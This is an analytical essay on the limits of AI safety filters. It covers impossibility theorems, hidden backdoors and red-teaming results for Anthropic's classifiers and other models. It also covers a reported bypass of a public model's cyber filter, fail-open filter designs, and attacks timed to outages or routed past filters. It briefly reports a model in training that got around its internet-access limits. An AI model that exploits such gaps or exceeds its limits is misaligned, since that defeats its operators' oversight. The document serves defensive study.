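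A filter as strong as the model also fails if the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove versions of the input theorem in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the model can decrypt. No filter that runs in a feasible amount of time can detect these hidden requests, even if it is stronger than the model. This is a concern for operators who suspect that somebody has tampered with the model, but much less so for those whose chatbot is just too obliging.

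An option that takes less compute is to let the model solve the puzzle and then inspect its activations. Once the model has decoded the request, the plain version may be present there, and a probe could detect it. The theorems don't cover probes, because they only consider filters that cannot read the model's internals. But a school that only rents its chatbot cannot use a probe, and access to the internals doesn't guarantee success. According to SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, computer scientists have shown how to plant backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) that are as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, although the work concentrated on relatively simple models.

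Blocking everything the filter cannot interpret stops crude disguises, but not the one in the theorem, because the filter can interpret that message as a question about triangles. To be sure of stopping such messages, the school would have to allow only text that it had approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues observe that the model would then work like a large lookup table. Even if the school offered a menu of just 200 approved questions, pupils could still combine the answers, and a teacher checking every set of three would have 1,313,400 sets to read.

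The filter could also rewrite each message before the chatbot reads it, which might scramble a puzzle hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too, but only for the kinds of edit that a watermark can survive. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a particular model's work. No known watermark survives every edit, so the proof doesn't rule out heavier rewriting. But heavier rewriting makes the chatbot more likely to answer a question that the pupil didn't ask.

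NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Most operators would accept less protection than that. The proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that gets through, and Vassilev doesn't conclude that guardrails are useless. He wants operators to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. To do that, operators have to pay for people who search constantly for weaknesses, for continual updates, and for ways to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

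A better filter is the most practical of the possible solutions, and the theorems do little to undermine it. In the idealised setting, the attacker does have a computational advantage. Making a puzzle ten times as long takes three or four extra steps, while solving it would take a filter 900,000 more. But the attacker in that setting also has a model built to cooperate. A real attacker has to find a disguise that an existing chatbot will follow without making mistakes. Claude Opus 4 was less accurate when requests were disguised, which suggests that disguise can be a serious handicap for the attacker. A filter that forces attackers to use elaborate disguises is therefore useful even if it misses some of them.

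### Can judgement be separate from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's judgement cannot be separated from its intelligence. They picture a powerful AI as a brain in a vat, with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs, and argue that these filters cannot make the brain safe.

They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could monitor other AIs that do. Bengio's group accepts that such a monitor must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that the two systems have different jobs. A system that pursues no goals may be a poor choice to run a laboratory's purchasing but might still recognize a dangerous order.

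The slogan is partly right. In the example with 100,000 squarings, only the model has the request in plain form, so it is in the best position to refuse. In the formal theorem, the vulnerable model responds to a disguised request almost exactly as the honest model would respond to the same request in plain words. If the honest model would refuse, the vulnerable one will too, and the disguise doesn't help the attacker. The theorem describes a threat only because it assumes that the honest model will answer some harmful requests.

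However, the proofs only limit what external filters can do. They don't show that a model can be trained to refuse every covert request. Even if developers invest at least as much in safety as in capability, as the later paper says they must, that may not be enough. The input theorem rules out filters that are much weaker than the model, but it doesn't show that equally strong ones would succeed. And if some harms become apparent only when somebody acts on a reply, as Ball and colleagues believe, the model may not foresee them either. The commercial chatbots in the attack that Quanta described answered despite their own safety training.

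## How well have deployed filters resisted attack?

No filter stops every attack, so operators need to know whether getting past one will take an attacker ten minutes or several weeks. Probably the fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The company uses these filters to keep its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed the filters, set the rules of the tests and published the results, so its figures are worth comparing with those of outside testers.

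### How Anthropic turns rules into a filter

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-English rules that set out which subjects the model may discuss and which it may not. The version for chemical weapons lists explaining school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden. Including permitted subjects helps limit false positives, since a filter trained only on forbidden ones might flag all chemistry.

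In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues had a language model that had not been trained to refuse write questions on the subjects in both lists, then write harmless and harmful answers to each question. Another model removed any refusals. They varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. Then they added ordinary harmless questions and answers and trained a language model to tell the harmful examples from the rest. Filters trained on a wider range of disguises generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

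Staff can change the filter by editing the rules and generating new examples, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology filter after consulting experts inside and outside the company. But someone has to think of a danger and write it down before staff can train the filter to detect it.

### The first public test

The 2025 prototype had one filter for prompts and another that scored the reply after every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop the model mid-sentence. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part.

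The testers had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. For each question, the researchers made a checklist of the points that an unguarded model usually included. A language model graded the answers the testers obtained against the checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past the filters (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000". They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered at least seven. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

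Whether the testers broke the filter depends on what counts as breaking it. Anthropic found no universal jailbreak, but in later tests it classed any attack that got answers to six of eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability, and seven out of ten is close to that. On the other hand, the marking probably overstated the attackers' success. The best reports tended to reword a question until it was almost innocent, or to produce very long answers that gained points through length. The researchers concluded that the marking scheme was the weakest part of the setup.

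One report at first seemed to answer everything, but the output filter had flagged the replies correctly. The fault, which no improvement to the classifier would have fixed, was a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a reply was flagged.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was a much bigger practical problem. Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

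The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% describe different filters, though people often quote them together. The human testers attacked the version that refused nearly half of all traffic. The researchers tested the usable version with automated attacks, including 5,681 attempts that relied on techniques absent from the filter's training data. With the filter, the model refused over 95% of such attempts, compared with 14% without it. That is a large improvement, but the automated attacks couldn't adapt to the filter as a person would.

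### Later versions

Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design further and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these let testers get answers to every target question, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. These findings led Anthropic to move to an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and reply together.

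When someone scatters a harmful request through a long prompt, it helps if the filter also reads the reply. The model often has to put the pieces back together before it can answer, so the filter may recognize the request in the reply even if it missed the pieces in the prompt.

Anthropic added the cascade to reduce compute, but it also made choosing a threshold easier. A single filter needs a high threshold to avoid refusing harmless users. The first filter in a cascade refuses nobody, so Anthropic can set its threshold low and let the second filter, which uses more compute, clear most of the false alarms.

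In the first cascade, the initial filter was a language model about a third the size of the second. It still used about 77% of the compute because it had to read everything. Anthropic then replaced it with an activation probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the guarded model has already calculated.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million test queries | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
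|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade starting with a small guard model | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The newest design adds less than 1% to running costs, assuming the oldest design here added about as much as the 2025 version did (23.7%).

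The improvement in false positives is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 study, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it. All these figures are shares of total traffic, which is nearly all harmless, so they are close to the false-positive rate.

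The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker, because the counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the newest filter were no better than the oldest. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

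Queries are also an awkward unit, because a tester who automates more of them will lower the rate per query even if the filter is no better. Testers sent about 114 queries an hour to the newest system over an estimated 1,736 hours, presumably using scripts for many of them.

The time taken to find an attack is arguably more informative, though by this measure the newest system is less clearly ahead. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while the exchange classifier's only universal jailbreak took 100 hours.

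No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. A count of zero in a bounty programme therefore depends partly on who took part.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own experts attack the safeguards of leading AI companies. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

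An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public technique that got one leading system to help with biological misuse. For another leading system, released six months later, an expert needed over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new technique. The two attacks succeeded at similarly high rates.

This is good evidence that a company can make attacks take much longer to find. The comparison covers only two systems, which the Institute doesn't name, so it doesn't show that the whole industry became 40 times safer in six months. The measure also leaves out whether the model's answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. A novice would probably take far longer than seven hours to find such an attack.

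Protection can be just as uneven within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. One would expect this gap if the extra filters had been trained only on biology.

More capable models aren't reliably better protected either. The Institute compared systems' scores on a test of hard science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

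For the AI Security Leaderboard, prepared in July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested newer models more mechanically. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They tried these in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain.

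For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimate that finding a universal attack by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found no universal attacks for Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Safeguards can improve in one domain without improving in others. Ten of the expert attacks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

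| Test | Who or what attacked | What counts as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty for its newest system | Paid testers | One attack answers at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | One break in about 1,736 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | The Institute's own experts | One attack works across a range of forbidden requests, with answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's | A break in every system tested, after 10 minutes to over seven hours in the two cases it compares |
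| Timm and colleagues | Fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | One attack succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain | From no breaks to 385 among 500 expert attacks, depending on the model |

The Institute's experts broke every system they tested, while Timm and colleagues could not break four of theirs. The two groups tested different sets of models, but their methods also differed. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, while the Institute's experts could develop a new attack for each system. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, so the leaderboard is more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for confirming that others are strong.

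Its finding of no successes in 1,000 random attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so even a much lower rate would leave many working attacks to find.

Both groups measured whole systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from filters. In the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues tried a random sample of their testers' prompts on several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with trained refusals. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The low starting figure probably reflects how heavily the testers had reworded the questions. The filters provided nearly all the protection against these prompts, though the sample included only prompts written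 for one particular system.

### Claude Fable 5: one model, two levels of protection

Anthropic relied on filters even more heavily when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights. They therefore have the same knowledge and trained refusals.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their external safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software.

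The products behave like the same model only when no filter intervenes. At launch, if a classifier flagged a request in Claude's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it and the app notified the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason by default, but could turn on the fallback.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly shows how much depended on the cyber filter. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 40%. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws from a description, they scored 83.8% and 78.1%. The filter was therefore guarding a large advantage in building attacks and a much smaller one in reproducing known flaws.

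The filter flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench sessions (99.3%). Nobody had disguised these tasks, so the result measures the filter's coverage rather than its resistance to attack. On average, the filter flagged a session only after 27 turns, and sessions could last 300. Overall, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### The bypass and the suspension

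Within days, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On 12 June, the government placed both models under export controls, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

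The company spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added guardrails as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government.

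Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and an adaptive attacker would try others. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so the effect on ordinary programmers can't be estimated.

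### A minor bypass, or too much resting on one layer?

Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got past the filter without obtaining anything it was mainly meant to protect.

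The company had planned for this kind of failure by giving the filter a wide safety margin. The filter blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack that gets slightly past it reaches those first. The school could similarly block all questions about area to be sure of catching question 7. A pupil who then tricked the chatbot into giving the formula for the area of a rectangle would have beaten the filter, but would still be far from the answer of 312 square metres.

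Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of this, since it wanted to resume selling its product, but it reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. Timm and colleagues ran the leaderboard's tests in the week of 13 July, after the new classifier was in place, and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in cybersecurity or any other domain.

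There was no agreed way to measure how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion favours Anthropic's case, because weaker models could already do the same work. It also means that the same bypass would score as less serious as other models caught up.

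The opposing argument is that the system's design depends heavily on its filters. Fable 5 has all the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release without additional filters. In biology, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the filter misses a request, only the trained refusals and later checks for misuse remain. Anthropic describes this arrangement as defence in depth, but it would have had little reason to restrict Mythos 5 if it had thought those other protections were enough.

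Anthropic responded to a failure of its classifiers by training a better classifier. This closes one gap but does not make the system less dependent on classifiers.

The evidence supports Anthropic's account of this bypass better than the claim that it exposed a serious danger. A filter that fails only at the edge of its safety margin has still mostly worked. The suspension isn't good evidence of severity, because its scope depended on Anthropic's inability to check nationality. But weaker models' ability to match these results doesn't show what the technique might have achieved on a harder task. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't publish figures that would let an outsider check.

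The complaint about the design would be just as valid if Amazon had found no bypass, because the public model would still have had the restricted model's abilities behind its filters. Anthropic has kept this design in the next pair of releases. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the pair, describes them as the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable.

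## What happens when a filter crashes or is skipped?

The Amazon researchers had to get past a running filter, but nobody needs to disguise a request when the filter isn't running. A pupil can type question 7 word for word, and whether the chatbot answers depends on a choice a programmer made when connecting the filter to the chatbot, perhaps without much thought.

A working filter returns a verdict of pass or block. The program that calls the filter must also handle cases where no verdict arrives. The simplest options are to treat the missing verdict as a pass (failing open) or as a block (failing closed).

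Suppose the school runs both filters on one server, which crashes at 9 p.m., just before a pupil sends question 7.

| Step | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| The school's program sends the question to the input filter | No verdict arrives | No verdict arrives |
| The program waits two seconds and gives up | It sends the question to the chatbot | It stops |
| The chatbot's turn | It works out the answer | It never receives the question |
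| The program sends the reply to the output filter | No verdict arrives, so the program shows the reply | There is no reply to check |
| What the pupil sees | "The painted area is 312 square metres." | "The service is unavailable. Please try again later." |

At the same moment, another pupil asks what a hypotenuse is. The fail-open chatbot explains it, while the fail-closed chatbot shows the error message again. The fail-open chatbot seems normal to its users, so the school won't learn of the crash unless somebody is watching the server.

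### How a filter can stop protecting

A slow filter can be as useless as a crashed one, because the program that calls it will eventually time out. In April 2026, delays at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, made some of its scanning for leaks of confidential data unavailable for ten minutes, according to *DLP API Currently Unavailable* (2026) on Pingoru, a website that collects companies' fault notices. Timeouts are in one way more worrying than crashes, because the sender has some influence over them. Long or complicated messages usually take longer to check, so in a fail-open system the messages that most need checking may be the most likely to get through unchecked.

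A filter can also run without errors and still fail to protect anyone because its settings are wrong. It may detect a harmful request that the system then lets through. Some operators want this behavior, and Microsoft's *Content filtering* (2024) describes an "annotate only" setting, available to approved customers, that labels harmful content without blocking it. The setting is dangerous only if the operator believes the filter is blocking content.

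Unsupported input, such as the photo of question 7, causes a similar problem if the program lets through whatever the filter can't read.

Finally, a request may take a route that never calls the filter. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, described what looks like such a case on Microsoft's support forum. Klymok attached a filter to a model, built an agent on the model and tried to set off every category of the filter. The agent answered as if the filter weren't there. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked when customers tested it directly, but that this older version of the platform might not apply it when an agent called the model. Other users had reported much the same problem. The moderator's explanation is unconfirmed and leaves the underlying cause open. Klymok found the gap only by testing the agent, since a test of the filter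 alone would have missed it.

Engineers usually notice a crash and restart the server, but a wrong setting or an unfiltered route can last for months because the system keeps running and no alarm goes off.

### What providers document

Google sells a filter called Model Armor. Google's cloud platform can call it before a prompt reaches a Gemini model and again before the customer's application receives the reply. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three conditions under which the platform skips the check and continues with the request:

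- Model Armor isn't available in a region where the platform operates.
- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.
- An error occurs within Model Armor.

Google says this design keeps the service available when connections fail, but acknowledges that it can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or replies.

The same integration fails closed in at least one case, returning an error when the platform sends a request to a region that lacks the customer's template (a saved set of filter rules). An operator would probably not expect this, since a missing filter lets the request through.

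Model Armor leaves other gaps even when it is working. The integration doesn't screen uploaded files such as PDFs, so a customer who wants them checked has to send them to Model Armor separately. It also covers only one method of requesting a reply from Gemini. When a customer turns on Model Armor for a whole project with Google's standard command, it inspects traffic by default but doesn't block any, and the customer has to enable logging to see the results.

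Google's platform also has built-in safety filters, but customers can't always use them together with Model Armor. If a request specifies a Model Armor template, the platform ignores the built-in filters. If the customer uses project-wide Model Armor settings and configures the built-in filters, both run and the stricter result applies. Google doesn't mention the platform reverting to the built-in filters when Model Armor is unreachable, so running both is probably safer in an outage. If a customer sets up neither, the only safeguard is the model's own behaviour.

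Microsoft also designed its filter to fail open. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The 2024 version of the page described the same behaviour.

Microsoft includes an error in the response with the message "The contents are not filtered" and advises developers to check for it. A developer who does so can make the application fail closed by withholding the reply. However, the response still carries the standard HTTP code for success, and the model's answer ends normally, so an application that checks only whether the request succeeded will show the unfiltered answer.

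LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an organisation's requests to models from different companies. It can also use Model Armor, but according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, LiteLLM refuses a request by default if Model Armor returns an error. The same filter therefore fails open on Google's platform and closed behind LiteLLM. The program that calls the filter determines which happens, so an operator can't find out by studying the filter alone and would do better to switch it off in a test.

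By default, LiteLLM also blocks documents that it can't submit for scanning: those over 4 megabytes, those it can't decode and those that arrive only as a link. One setting makes it fail open in all these cases, and a narrower one lets links through while still blocking when Model Armor fails.

Even the strict default doesn't cover images, because Model Armor can't scan them through this connection. LiteLLM might refuse a pupil's oversized PDF but accept an unscanned photo of question 7. The filter also runs only if the operator turns it on for every request or an individual request enables it. If the operator misses this, requests that don't enable the filter go through unscanned, even though the default is to block requests when the filter fails.

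### Permission or exclusion

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included fail-safe defaults among their design principles for controlling access to stored information. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. They argued that a mistake in such a system usually locks out people who should get in, and those people complain. A system that grants access unless it has a reason to refuse tends to let in people who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

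They also set out complete mediation, the rule that every access must pass a check, including during recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A fail-open filter breaks this rule by design, since the system keeps answering while the check is unavailable.

A filter can't follow fail-safe defaults as strictly as a file system can. A file system can keep a list of who may open each file, but the school can't list every harmless question about maths. The school can instead require the filter to approve each question before the chatbot answers, so that a crash doesn't count as approval. The filter may still misjudge some questions.

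This difference could have mattered in a recent fault at Cloudflare. The company sells AI Security for Apps, which checks prompts on their way to a customer's AI application. The product's detection of unsafe topics was failing intermittently on 27 October 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026). Cloudflare announced the problem at 16:31 UTC and reported three minutes later that it was working on a fix. It did not say in either update whether the affected prompts were blocked or reached customers' applications unchecked.

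The effect of a crashed or skipped filter may have varied from customer to customer. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that the product detects threats and customers use firewall rules to decide how to handle them. If the detector had not checked a prompt, a rule that blocks prompts flagged as unsafe would presumably let it through, while a rule that admits only cleared prompts would block it.

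A safeguard can also detect a problem but fail to stop it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around limits on its internet access. An alert reached staff, but the automatic stop didn't work, and they had to end the run by hand two and a half hours later.

Cloudflare's other notices give mixed support to the idea that people notice wrongful refusals sooner. In May 2026, AI Gateway, the company's service for routing requests to models, didn't correctly scan certain prompts for confidential data for 21 minutes (Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) reproduces the notice). Earlier that month, a change to the same service may have caused it to reject valid requests for about ten hours, as Pingoru's *Incorrect rejection of 400 errors for AI Gateway* (2026) records. Ten hours is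 a long time, though the fault affected only requests made in one particular way.

A fault in Cloudflare's bot detection, a separate product, fits the principle better. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) reports that the company needed an additional review to discover that the fault had begun before 1 April. It switched off the affected detections and was still turning them back on in mid-May. A few notices from one company are too little evidence to establish the principle, but they show that a detector can malfunction for weeks before anyone knows when the fault began.

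### What a small outage does to the miss rate

Cloud companies often promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. How much that downtime matters for a filter depends on how good the filter is and on who knows about the outage.

Suppose a fail-open filter is down for a fraction d of the time. It misses a share m of harmful requests while it is running and all of them while it is down. If harmful requests arrive evenly through the year, its overall miss rate is

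(1 − d)m + d

If 0.1% of harmful requests go through unchecked because the filter crashes or is skipped, a filter that normally misses 5% of harmful requests will miss about 5.1%. A filter that normally misses 0.1% will miss about 0.2%, or about twice as many.

In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful requests a day, or 36,500 a year, the outages let through roughly 35 extra requests a year with either filter. The operator would hardly notice these with the first filter, which already misses 1,825 a year, but they roughly double the total for the second, which misses about 37.

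Once a filter is very accurate, further gains in accuracy are therefore of limited value unless the operator also deals with outages. Cutting the second filter's miss rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, with the same downtime, would lower the overall rate only from 0.2% to 0.11%. Leaving the classifier unchanged but making the filter fail closed would lower it slightly further, to 0.1%.

All these figures hold only if harmful requests are no more common during an outage than at other times. But an attacker may notice that a filter is down, perhaps because the provider has announced it or because a request that used to fail now works. The yearly average doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can wait for an outage.

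| Situation | Filter that misses 5% when running | Filter that misses 0.1% when running |
|---|---|---|
| It never goes down | 5% | 0.1% |
| It is down 0.1% of the time, and harmful requests arrive evenly | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| The same downtime, but attackers save 1% of harmful requests for an outage | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| It never goes down, but 2% of harmful requests take a route that doesn't call it | 6.9% | 2.1% |
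| One attacker's own miss rate, if they send requests only during outages | 100% | 100% |

The 1% and 2% are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show that a small share of unfiltered requests can greatly raise a good filter's miss rate. If 1% of harmful requests are timed for an outage, the better filter's overall miss rate is twelve times its rated one. The unfiltered route raises the miss rate even more without any crash, which is a good reason to investigate reports like Klymok's before addressing server reliability.

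An attacker who sends queries while the filter is down doesn't need many hours, because one useful answer would be enough for some kinds of harm. The testers of Anthropic's newest system sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, one person could send about 1,000 unfiltered queries in 8.76 hours.

The average is even less useful if an attacker can cause the outage. An attacker who can overload the filter decides when it fails and for how long, so the 0.1% no longer measures the reliability of the servers. If the filter fails open, the attacker doesn't have to solve any of the problems that make covert attacks difficult.

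### What it costs to fail closed

The main drawback of failing closed is lost service. In the example with 1,000,000 requests a day, a filter that is down 0.1% of the time would cause the system to refuse an average of 1,000 requests a day. That is only a fifth of the 5,000 harmless requests that the example filter already flags by mistake, but the refusals would all come during outages. In an hour-long outage, the service would turn away nearly 42,000 requests in a row.

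The refusals also stop very little harm on average. During an outage, the system refuses about 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. When the example filter is running, it wrongly flags about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. An operator might reasonably accept the filter's error rate but not the refusals during an outage.

That is a strong argument for failing open if a miss means that a customer-service chatbot tells a rude joke, but a weak one if a miss could help someone make a biological weapon, because preventing that matters more than avoiding 10,000 error messages. The argument also depends on harmful requests arriving evenly over time. If attackers saved 1% of theirs for outages, the service would refuse only about 900 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. Once attackers learned that the system failed closed, they would have no reason to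 wait for an outage.

A provider that serves thousands of businesses doesn't know which of them face serious risks. This may be why Google and Microsoft favour availability, since most of their customers would probably complain more about lost service than about a few unfiltered replies. But the customers with the most to lose then have to discover the default and work around it themselves.

A layer that every request must pass through can also take the whole service down. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, OpenAI reported a "full outage" of ChatGPT, according to TechInformed. Computer Weekly traces a later Cloudflare outage to a change the company made to address a security vulnerability. Neither outage was the failure of an AI filter, but a service with a fail-closed filter depends on that filter in the same way for every request.

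An attacker may want this result. Saltzer and Schroeder counted blocking legitimate users from a system as a security violation, alongside reading or changing information without permission. Anyone who can overload a fail-closed filter can shut down the chatbot for everyone. For example, a pupil who hasn't started the exam might welcome an outage on the last evening, even though it wouldn't reveal the answer to question 7.

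A working filter can also deny service. On Claude Fable 5, a document can trigger a block on its own, so someone who wants to disrupt an agent may only need to put alarming text where the agent will read it. Failing open wouldn't prevent this, because the filter hasn't failed. An operator can reduce the damage by rejecting only the suspicious document so the agent can continue its other work, and by limiting how much of the filter's capacity any one account can use.

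Even with these risks, failing closed seems the better default wherever a single miss could do serious harm. An attacker who overloads a fail-open filter gets the forbidden answers, possibly without anyone noticing, while overloading a fail-closed filter causes a disruption that the operator will soon hear about. But the disruption might be the greater danger in a hospital whose staff rely on a chatbot for urgent information, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

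### Falling back to something weaker

When a filter fails, operators have options besides answering every request or answering none. The program can hold requests that aren't urgent until the filter is working again. It can also try a second copy of the filter on another server, which helps if the first server crashes but not if a faulty update breaks both copies.

A more ambitious option is to send requests to a weaker model while the filter is down. Users still get answers, but an attacker who waited for or caused the outage gets a model that knows less about the dangerous subject.

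Anthropic already uses a weaker model for requests that Fable 5's classifier flags. But if the router treats a missing verdict as no flag, a classifier crash will send every request to the strong model. To be safe in an outage, the router must default to the weaker model and use the strong one only when the classifier has cleared the request. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to strong-model access.

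The weaker model also needs enough computing capacity to take on all the traffic at short notice, and any filters it has must not depend on the crashed server. An attacker could still cause an outage to give everyone worse answers, a milder form of denial of service. If a less capable model took over an agent's difficult job halfway through, it might do damage, so pausing the job may be safer.

The fallback works only if the weaker model is too weak to cause the harm. That is plausible for advanced biology or for building attacks on software, where models differ greatly in ability. A weaker model would not help the school, because even a weak one can subtract 96 from 408. When the school's filter goes down, the pupils would need a fallback that can't answer question 7 at all, such as a page of worked examples.

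## What protection remains inside the model when the filter is gone?

When the school's filter goes down, the chatbot still has whatever protections its training gave it. How effective they are depends on how the filter was lost. If a server crashed, pupils can still only type messages, and the model's trained refusals are as strong as before. If someone has copied the weights to their own computer, engineers can't restore the filter there, and that person can train the model further until it stops refusing.

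### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training usually begins with examples. Developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the weights to make each word of those refusals more likely. For each word, training reduces the loss

−log p

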